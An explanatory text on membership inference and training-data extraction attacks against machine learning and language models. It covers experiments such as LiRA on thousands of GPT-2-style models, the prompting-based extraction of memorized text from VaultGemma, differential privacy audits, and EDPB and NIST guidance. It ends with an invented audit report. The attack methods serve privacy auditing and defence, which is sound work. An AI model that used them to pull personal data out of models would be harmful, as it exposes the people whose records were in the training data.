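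Repetition made detection much easier. The effect on arXiv papers grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. The TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level above one copy.

### LiRA on thousands of language models

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues asked whether earlier attacks had failed because they were weak or because language models reveal little about membership. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web pages from C4, a public collection. They trained each model on a random half of a fixed pool of up to about 100 million texts.

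LiRA performed better with more shadow models, but with diminishing returns. Against a model with 140 million parameters, increasing the number from 256 to 512 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Hayes and colleagues therefore used 128 in most experiments.

Each model was trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, to imitate normal practice. This ratio is a widely used rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation.

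| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than chance on every model, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Attacks that use only the target model's loss generally stay much closer to 0.5 in controlled tests, as they did in the experiments of Duan and Banaei. LiRA also used the loss here, but the loss was useful because LiRA adjusts it for each text's difficulty. When Hayes and colleagues gave LiRA the average logit instead, its AUC for the 140-million-parameter model fell from 0.678 to 0.576.

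LiRA's AUC did not rise steadily with model size, because larger models also trained on more data. When Hayes and colleagues trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, LiRA detected more members as model size increased.

More passes over the training data had a larger effect. A 44-million-parameter model trained once on its full dataset had an AUC of 0.620. Training twice on half the data, which takes the same amount of computation, raised the AUC to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model trained on only about 500,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and almost 1 after thirteen.

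Removing duplicates barely changed the AUC, from 0.683 to 0.680. This is a weak test of whether near-duplicates hide membership, because the procedure removed only texts with a long shared beginning, about 4% of the collection.

Hayes and colleagues present these results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting. The bound may not hold for leading commercial models, which are far larger than any model they trained. It could also be too high for an outside attacker, since Jälkö and colleagues showed that drawing all the training sets from one pool can make texts look more exposed.

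### Unstable verdicts on single texts

Attack results can differ widely between training runs, and an average AUC does not show this variation. In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models with 140 million parameters on random halves of 16.8 million texts, so each text was a member for about 64 of them. They attacked each model in turn, using the others as shadow models. LiRA classified a text as a member if its likelihood ratio was above one, a lenient rule that does not keep the false positive rate low.

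The probability of correctly identifying a member averaged 54.3%. For the same text, the standard deviation of this probability across target models averaged 14 percentage points and exceeded 20 for many texts.

In a second experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 models with 302 million parameters on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random order of the batches. The AUC was stable at about 0.75, and LiRA detected 7.3% of members on average at an FPR of 0.1%. But about 15% of those correct detections were of texts that LiRA flagged in 52 to 75 of the 127 models, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. Under a looser definition of instability, which covers texts flagged in roughly 28% to 72% of the models, 42% of the correct detections were unstable.

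An unstable text can still be highly exposed in the sense of per-sample vulnerability. Suppose LiRA flags a text in half of the models trained on it and in 0.1% of the models trained without it. An attacker would miss the text in half of the models trained on it, but a positive verdict would still be strong evidence of membership. Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct verdict on an unstable text is luck rather than reliable knowledge of membership, which is too strong as a statement about privacy. Their experiment doesn't show how many of the unstable texts are like the one in this example, because its 0.1% FPR is an average over all non-members and the FPR for a single text could be higher.

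### Which texts are exposed, and whether a model can repeat them

Hayes and colleagues found that texts from later in training tended to be more vulnerable, although text length complicated the pattern. Models seem to forget part of what they learn from a single text as training continues. Banaei and colleagues tracked this forgetting across 24 checkpoints. Documents inserted in the first sixth of mid-training retained 21% of their peak effect at the end, while those inserted in roughly the last sixth retained 82%.

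However, the early documents had a peak about four times as high, because each training step changes the model less as the stage goes on. The two tendencies nearly cancelled out, and both groups ended with an effect of about 0.018. A different schedule could produce a different result, so a text's position in the training data is not a reliable guide to its exposure.

Membership inference differs from *extraction*, which gets a model to reproduce its training text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for a 140-million-parameter model, of which 713 were in the training data. They gave the model 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. The highest probability was 0.7%, and most were below 10⁻⁴³. They found no correlation between the success of the two attacks.

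The difference makes sense because membership inference depends on how much training changed a passage's probability, while extraction requires that probability to be high. If training lowers the loss by 0.022 per token, the average in the OLMo experiment, the probability of a 50-token passage roughly triples. A passage that started at 10⁻⁴⁴ would still be practically impossible to extract. Conversely, a model may recite a famous speech even if removing any one copy from the training data would change nothing.

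### Can a membership test prove that a model trained on a text?

Authors and publishers who sue AI developers would like to use membership inference to prove that a model was trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this is statistically unsound. A positive result is convincing only if the attack would rarely give the same result on a model that had not trained on the text. Measuring this false positive rate would require models trained like the target but without the text. But plaintiffs don't know what else was in the training data and can't afford to retrain a large model.

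Using other texts for comparison is risky because later texts differ in date as well as membership, and similar texts can trigger false positives. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often labeled non-members as members when they closely resembled a real member. A developer accused in court could use those errors to discredit the test.

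In the OLMo experiment, the inserted documents included many arXiv papers, and loss fell by 0.042 even on arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had held out. Inserting a paper lowered its loss by only another 0.023. Without comparable non-members, an author could mistake the effect of training on similar papers for proof that the model was trained on their own.

Zhang and colleagues propose three sounder kinds of evidence. The first is a canary that the author chooses at random before publication. For example, an author could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one inside a text, and keep the other 999 secret. If the model never trained on the published string, the chance that this string has the lowest loss of the 1,000 is exactly 0.1%. The second is a watermark, a hidden random pattern in the published data that can support a similar test. The third is extraction, since a model is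 very unlikely to reproduce a long, distinctive passage by chance. The results of Hayes and colleagues suggest that extraction will miss most texts that a model trained on only once, so a failed attempt is not evidence that the text was absent from the training data.

An owner with many documents may not need a confident verdict on any one of them. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on large language models when the test combines several documents. Using the original run as the comparison model, Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a false positive rate of 5%. The number rose to 14 with a comparison model trained in a different data order, and to 87 with the checkpoint from before mid-training. After the later training that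 turns the model into a chat assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

The coin flips also let the publisher set the false positive rate (FPR). Suppose a publisher sorts 26 unpublished reports into 13 pairs of similar reports and flips a coin to decide which report in each pair to publish. The flips have 2¹³, or 8,192, equally likely outcomes. If the model trained on none of the reports, the real outcome is no more likely than any other to produce a large score difference between the published and unpublished reports. The publisher can calculate this difference for all 8,192 outcomes and claim training only if the real one is among the highest 5%. This fixes the FPR at 5% without retraining the target model.

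This reply doesn't justify the ordinary use of membership inference in a lawsuit. It relies on the same advance randomization as Zhang and colleagues' canaries, and a novelist whose books are already in print has no randomly withheld counterparts. The small number of pairs is also enough only if the comparison model closely resembles the audited one, and such a model is hard to obtain when the developer keeps the training recipe secret. Zhang and colleagues' objection therefore holds for a single published text and a closed model, but not for a collection that its owner randomized before publication.

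## How to interpret an audit of a deployed model

An audit tests one model with particular attacks and a particular kind of access. People who cite the result often leave out those conditions and say that the model is private, when the audit showed only that the attacks it tried had failed.

### What successful and failed attacks show

If an attack flags members far more often than comparable non-members, the model leaks membership to anyone with the same access and knowledge as the auditor. This finding holds even if later tests detect no leak. A failed attack does not show that the model is private, because another attack may still succeed. For example, the RelaxLoss defence hides members from the loss attack but not from LiRA.

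The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, also holds in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that testing a model against the best published attacks can show only that it resists those attacks.

A differential privacy guarantee covers every possible attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. If we apply the definition to the set of models on which an attack answers "member", it gives

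TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

for every sample, where δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, no attack can have a TPR above about 0.27%. With ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the guarantee permits a TPR of nearly 100%.

Even if a privacy guarantee permits an attack, that attack may not exist. Aerni and colleagues detected few canaries even in a DP-SGD model whose guarantee was practically meaningless. The upper bound on leakage from a guarantee can be very far above the lower bound from an attack.

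### From error rates to a lower bound on epsilon

Auditors can put both limits on the same scale by rearranging the inequality. An attack with known error rates shows that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR),

and the same argument for "non-member" verdicts gives ε ≥ ln((TNR − δ)/FNR). The auditor uses the larger of the two.

The error rates are estimates, so the bound has to allow for sampling error. Suppose an auditor trains a small classifier 1,000 times with a certain canary and 1,000 times without it, and fixes the attack's threshold in advance. The attack flags the canary in 300 of the models trained with it and in 10 of the others, so the estimated TPR is 30% and the estimated FPR is 1%. With a δ of 0.00001, which is too small to matter here, the formula gives ln(30), or 3.4.

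But ten false positives is a small count, and the true FPR could easily be higher. Exact binomial limits put the TPR at 27.2% or more and the FPR at 1.83% or less, each with 97.5% confidence. Both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, and they give

ε ≥ ln(0.272/0.0183) ≈ 2.7.

This result would be strong evidence of an error in the proof or the code if the developer had claimed ε = 2. It would be consistent with a claim of ε = 8 but wouldn't confirm it, because the true value could be anywhere from 2.7 upwards.

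The number of training runs also limits what an audit can show. Even if the attack had been right about all 2,000 models, the true FPR could be 0.37%, and the bound would be only 5.6. An auditor who tries many thresholds and reports the best one needs a further correction, because one of them will probably look good by chance.

The ε of a training algorithm describes its worst case, so a lower bound on ε from one canary applies to the whole algorithm. This does not mean that every patient in the training data is as exposed as the canary.

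### Audits that need only one training run

Early audits of differential privacy ran the audited program millions of times, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End* (2025). Even a few hundred runs are too many for a large model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) proposed a method that trains the model once but with many canaries. Liu, Boglioni and colleagues, in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, describe the procedure:

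1. Randomly choose which canaries go into the training data and which stay out.
2. Train the model once and compute a score, such as the loss, for every canary.
3. Guess "member" for the canaries that look most like members and "non-member" for those that look least like them. Abstain on the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses.

If the training algorithm satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the number of correct guesses tends to be no higher than the number of heads from flipping a coin once per guess, where the coin lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If an auditor gets 80 of 100 guesses right, the probability of heads must be at least 72% for 80 or more heads to have a 5% chance, so ε is at least about 0.96, with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 100 guesses would show only that ε is at least about 3.5.

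Jälkö and colleagues call the reliability of single-run audits fundamentally limited, citing 2025 papers by Xiang and colleagues and by Keinan and colleagues. The "name and shame" mechanism of Aerni and colleagues, which exposes only one person's record, shows how such a limit can arise. If that record is one of 1,000 canaries, an auditor with a single run can be certain about that canary but must guess blindly on the other 999. One correct guess is no evidence of leakage, since a coin flip would be right half the time. An auditor who ran the mechanism repeatedly and watched that one record would soon notice the leak.

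Liu and colleagues measured how little an auditor can learn from a single training run when only the finished model is available. They trained image classifiers with DP-SGD on 47,500 CIFAR-10 images, including half of a set of 5,000 canaries. When they ranked the canaries by a score such as the loss, the procedure of Steinke and colleagues gave an average lower bound of 0.16. They then adjusted for each canary's difficulty by training a second network on held-out images to predict the canary's score as a non-member, and the bound rose to 0.21. The highest average in any of their settings was 0.50, with a much smaller training set.

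These figures are probably somewhat too high for the stated 95% confidence, because Liu and colleagues tried many numbers of guesses and reported the best result for each run, as earlier studies had done. They note that lower bounds in this setting generally remain far below the theoretical guarantees. A bound of 0.2 for a model with a guarantee of ε = 8 could mean that the guarantee is loose or that the audit is weak, and the developer can't tell which from the bound alone.

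### What a PrivacyGuard report contains

*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source auditing library from Meta. One part runs attacks, including LiRA, RMIA and extraction attacks on language models, and another turns the attack scores into metrics and a summary report card. For membership inference, the metrics are AUC, accuracy and an "empirical epsilon" at various thresholds, each with a 95% confidence interval. For language models, the library also calculates how often a model reproduces its training text.

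In a demonstration on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues attacked one classifier with two versions of LiRA, using seven shadow models. The online version, which uses both "in" and "out" models, had an AUC of 0.61 and an empirical epsilon of 2.37, compared with 0.53 and 1.11 for the offline version, which uses only "out" models. A developer who ran only the offline attack would have underestimated the leakage.

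"Empirical epsilon" can refer to either end of a confidence interval. The library's general analysis reports the upper end, maximized over hundreds of thresholds, while the lower bound of 2.7 in the example above is the lower end at a threshold fixed in advance. In the demonstration, the interval for RMIA at one threshold ran from −0.75 to 1.76. An ε can't be negative, so this interval is compatible with no leakage, but someone who saw only the upper end might think the audit had demonstrated an ε of 1.76.

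The upper end of the interval reflects the sampling error of one attack. A stronger attack could exceed it, so it isn't a limit on the model's true leakage either.

The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the attack results, which treats the canaries as independent. The canaries are not independent when one model trains on all of them, so PrivacyGuard also includes a separate analysis for single-run audits.

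All these metrics describe a model or a set of canaries, not the exposure of a particular patient.

### Differences between the audited model and the product

Many attacks need the probability that the model assigns to the correct label or to each token. Chatbot users who see only text can't calculate a loss, but they can try repeatedly to make the model reproduce its training data.

Melis and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B, an open language model, with 10,000 emails from the former energy company Enron. They gave the model 50 tokens of each email and checked whether it would produce the next 50 exactly. When the model always chose the most probable token, it did so for 4.5% of the emails. With a common form of random sampling, only 1.4% had more than an even chance of appearing in a single attempt, but 6.8% had a chance above 1%. If the chance per attempt is p, the chance of at least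 one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% chance of outputting an email on each attempt, the email has an even chance of appearing at least once within 69 attempts. An audit that prompts the model only once per email would usually miss it.

A product may have filters that block some outputs. The EDPB points out that such measures can make it harder to obtain personal data through queries without hindering someone with direct access to the model. An audit of the filtered product therefore doesn't cover a release of the model's weights.

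If the developer later fine-tunes the model on other data, the differential privacy guarantee for the original records still holds, since anyone could do the same to a published model. The new records need their own guarantee. Attack results from before fine-tuning may not apply afterward, because fine-tuning may weaken some traces of the original data and preserve others. In the OLMo experiment, most of the average effect remained after the later chat training.

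A retrained version needs a new audit even if the data and code are the same, because an attack may miss a record in one version and detect it in the next. The differential privacy guarantee applies to each version separately, but an attacker who has two versions can combine information from both, so two versions with ε = 1 each have a joint guarantee of only ε = 2.

*Pre-registered empirical privacy for DP model releases*, a proposal for standardizing audits, notes that a company can replace the model behind an online service without announcing it, which makes earlier audits of that service irrelevant. An audit of downloadable weights can avoid this problem by including a digital fingerprint of the file.

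### Two audits of VaultGemma

The same proposal describes conflicting results for VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with differential privacy. In 2025 Google reported that it found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with the beginnings of training texts. In 2026 Diwan, Wang and Alabi used a different prompting strategy on 15,000 sequences from the Pile and reported that the model had memorized 7.6% of them exactly and 12.6% approximately. Untargeted prompts also produced some personal information that the researchers could verify from outside sources.

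Both results can be correct, because Google's test failed to extract text with one set of prompts and the later test succeeded with another.

The later result doesn't necessarily contradict the differential privacy guarantee either. VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences rather than people. If a passage appears in ten sequences, the guarantee for the passage has an ε ten times as large. A model can therefore memorize widely repeated text, including a person's contact details, without violating its guarantee.

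One proposal is for developers to publish a signed list of acceptable tests when they release a model, including the number of queries allowed and the result that would count against the privacy claim. They could not then dismiss an unfavourable result by saying that the auditor had used the wrong test. They could still choose weak tests, but readers could see that.

According to the proposal, an outsider with only the finished weights cannot currently calculate a formal lower bound on ε for a model trained from scratch. The calculation would require canaries that the developer had randomly included in the training data or left out, and most released models have no such canaries.

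### Releasing synthetic data instead of the model

A hospital might keep its model private and publish synthetic records the model generated. Outsiders then can't query the model for a loss, but the synthetic records can still reveal who was in the original data.

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested this with hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news and EU legal documents. They generated text with three methods, one that fine-tunes a language model on the private records and two that guide a model without training it. For each setting, they generated 100 synthetic datasets, about half of them from private data that included a target record.

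The ideal attack would compare how likely the whole synthetic dataset is with and without the target. This is too hard to compute, so Sun and colleagues used 32 proxies, simpler scores that should rise when the target was a member. Some count shared words or short character sequences, and others measure the distance between numerical representations of the texts.

Raw scores from different proxies are not comparable. If one proxy gives a similarity of 0.9 and another gives a log-probability of −40, an auditor can't tell from those numbers which record is more exposed. Sun and colleagues therefore calculate a record's vulnerability within one proxy and one attacker scenario, then compare ranks or standardized scores across proxies and scenarios. Scores from separate groups of target records aren't comparable either, because each group has its own non-members.

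Even within one proxy, a raw score has the same problem as a loss. A record full of stock phrases will resemble almost any synthetic dataset, whether or not it was in the private data. Sun and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing each score with its average over four reference datasets, two with the target and two without. When the attacker built the references from raw records, the adjustment raised the best AUC by only 0.009 on average, though in theory it should help a great deal. When the attacker could also run the generator, it gave no gain. Four datasets are probably too few to estimate a record's difficulty well.

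Synthetic text from the fine-tuned model leaked a lot of membership information when the developer used no differential privacy. On three of the four collections, the best proxy had an AUC of about 0.8 and identified 34% to 61% of unusual members at a false positive rate of at most 5%. An attacker with only the synthetic text did almost as well as one with reference data.

Among the legal documents, unusual records were also much more exposed than randomly chosen ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 50% of the unusual members and 12% of the randomly chosen members.

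With differential privacy, the best AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.65. This is weaker evidence than it looks for Sun and colleagues' conclusion that some leakage remains at every level of protection, because they chose the best of the 32 proxies after seeing the results. With about 50 member and 50 non-member datasets, an AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the best proxy could come close to 0.6 even if the synthetic text revealed nothing.

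Auditors can check an attack's result against the generator's privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.5, the attack identified 16% of members in one setting at a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 5%. The member and non-member datasets in this test differ by one replaced record. Even if a replacement counts as two changes, which doubles ε to 1, the guarantee limits the true positive rate (TPR) to e¹ × 5%, or about 14%. Unless the generator failed to meet its guarantee, chance and the choice of proxy must explain part of the result.

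Sun and colleagues found that, under differential privacy, the most vulnerable tenth of records accounted for about 40% of the total positive vulnerability. They present the shift towards a few records as suggestive, but the top tenth would account for about 44% if every record's measured vulnerability were random noise around zero. Noise would also explain why the records in this tenth changed from one setting to the next, and why no property of a record, such as its length or how unusual it was, reliably predicted its vulnerability.

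These doubts reflect how hard it is to measure small leaks with 100 datasets, so the synthetic data may still be unsafe. Using that many datasets took 27 to 30 hours of computing for a single setting on the legal documents.

### What official guidance asks of attack tests

EU data protection rules don't apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous. According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and national authorities should judge each case separately. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in the training data has to be insignificant, and so does the likelihood of obtaining it through queries. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

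The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject". This standard is closer to per-sample vulnerability than to an average over the training data, so a low average TPR is not enough to meet it.

Attack tests have a limited role in this assessment. The EDPB lists membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training data among the attacks that developers could test. Authorities should look at how many tests the developer ran and how good they were. They should also check how the developer selected and reduced the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and whether it documented all this. No single element is decisive. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use.

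A successful attack doesn't settle how much privacy risk a deployed model poses if the attack relies on unrealistic means. For example, an auditor who retrains a model 2,000 times to expose one canary has shown that the training procedure can leak information about a sample, but not that an insurer could expose a patient's data the same way.

Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), data count as anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. If the data fail one of these criteria, the developer has to analyse the risk further. An identification technique counts only if its results are precise and reliable enough to distinguish a person and treat them differently. For membership inference, this makes the positive predictive value important, which depends on the membership prior. The same data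 can be anonymous for one organization but not for another, since one may have information that the other lacks. The draft was open for public comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) is US guidance meant to help organizations judge such claims. It arranges the relevant factors in a pyramid and describes common ways that a mathematically sound method goes wrong in practice. Attack tests can check the implementation, because an attack that does better than the promised ε allows reveals a mistake.

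### Reading an audit report

Suppose a hospital receives the following invented report on a small X-ray classifier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.1, with a fingerprint of the weights |
| Developer's guarantee | ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001 for each patient |
| Attacker's access | The target X-ray and the model's probabilities |
| Test on real patients | LiRA with 64 shadow models flagged 80 of 20,000 members and 20 of 20,000 non-members |
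| Test on one canary | The attack flagged it in 300 of 1,000 models trained with it and 10 of 1,000 trained without it |
| Lower bound from the canary | ε ≥ 2.7 with 95% confidence |
| Appendix | The loss of every X-ray in the training data |

The hospital's staff might draw several conclusions from it.

| Statement | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model leaks some information about membership." | Yes | LiRA flagged four times as many members as non-members. |
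| "The other 19,920 members are safe." | No | A stronger attack might detect them. |
| "A patient whom LiRA flagged was in the training data." | No | One in five flagged patients was a non-member, and the share would be higher with a lower prior. |
| "The training procedure has an ε of at least 2.7." | Yes | The canary test shows this with 95% confidence. |
| "The audit confirmed that ε is at most 8." | No | Only a correct proof and implementation can establish an upper limit. |
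| "Our app shows only the diagnosis, so it leaks nothing." | No | The auditor did not test the app, and some attacks need only the predicted label. |
| "Version 2.2 is as private as version 2.1." | No | The auditor tested only version 2.1. |
| "The model is anonymous under EU law." | No | Attack tests are only part of that assessment, and this one found leakage. |
| "Patient 812 has a low loss, therefore a high risk." | No | The loss does not separate memorization from difficulty. |

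Patient 812's X-ray has a loss of 0.01, the same as samples A and B in the earlier example, which were at opposite extremes of exposure. The auditor therefore can't tell from the loss whether the X-ray's privacy risk is high or low. To find out, the auditor would have to compare models trained with the X-ray to models trained without it, as in the canary test.
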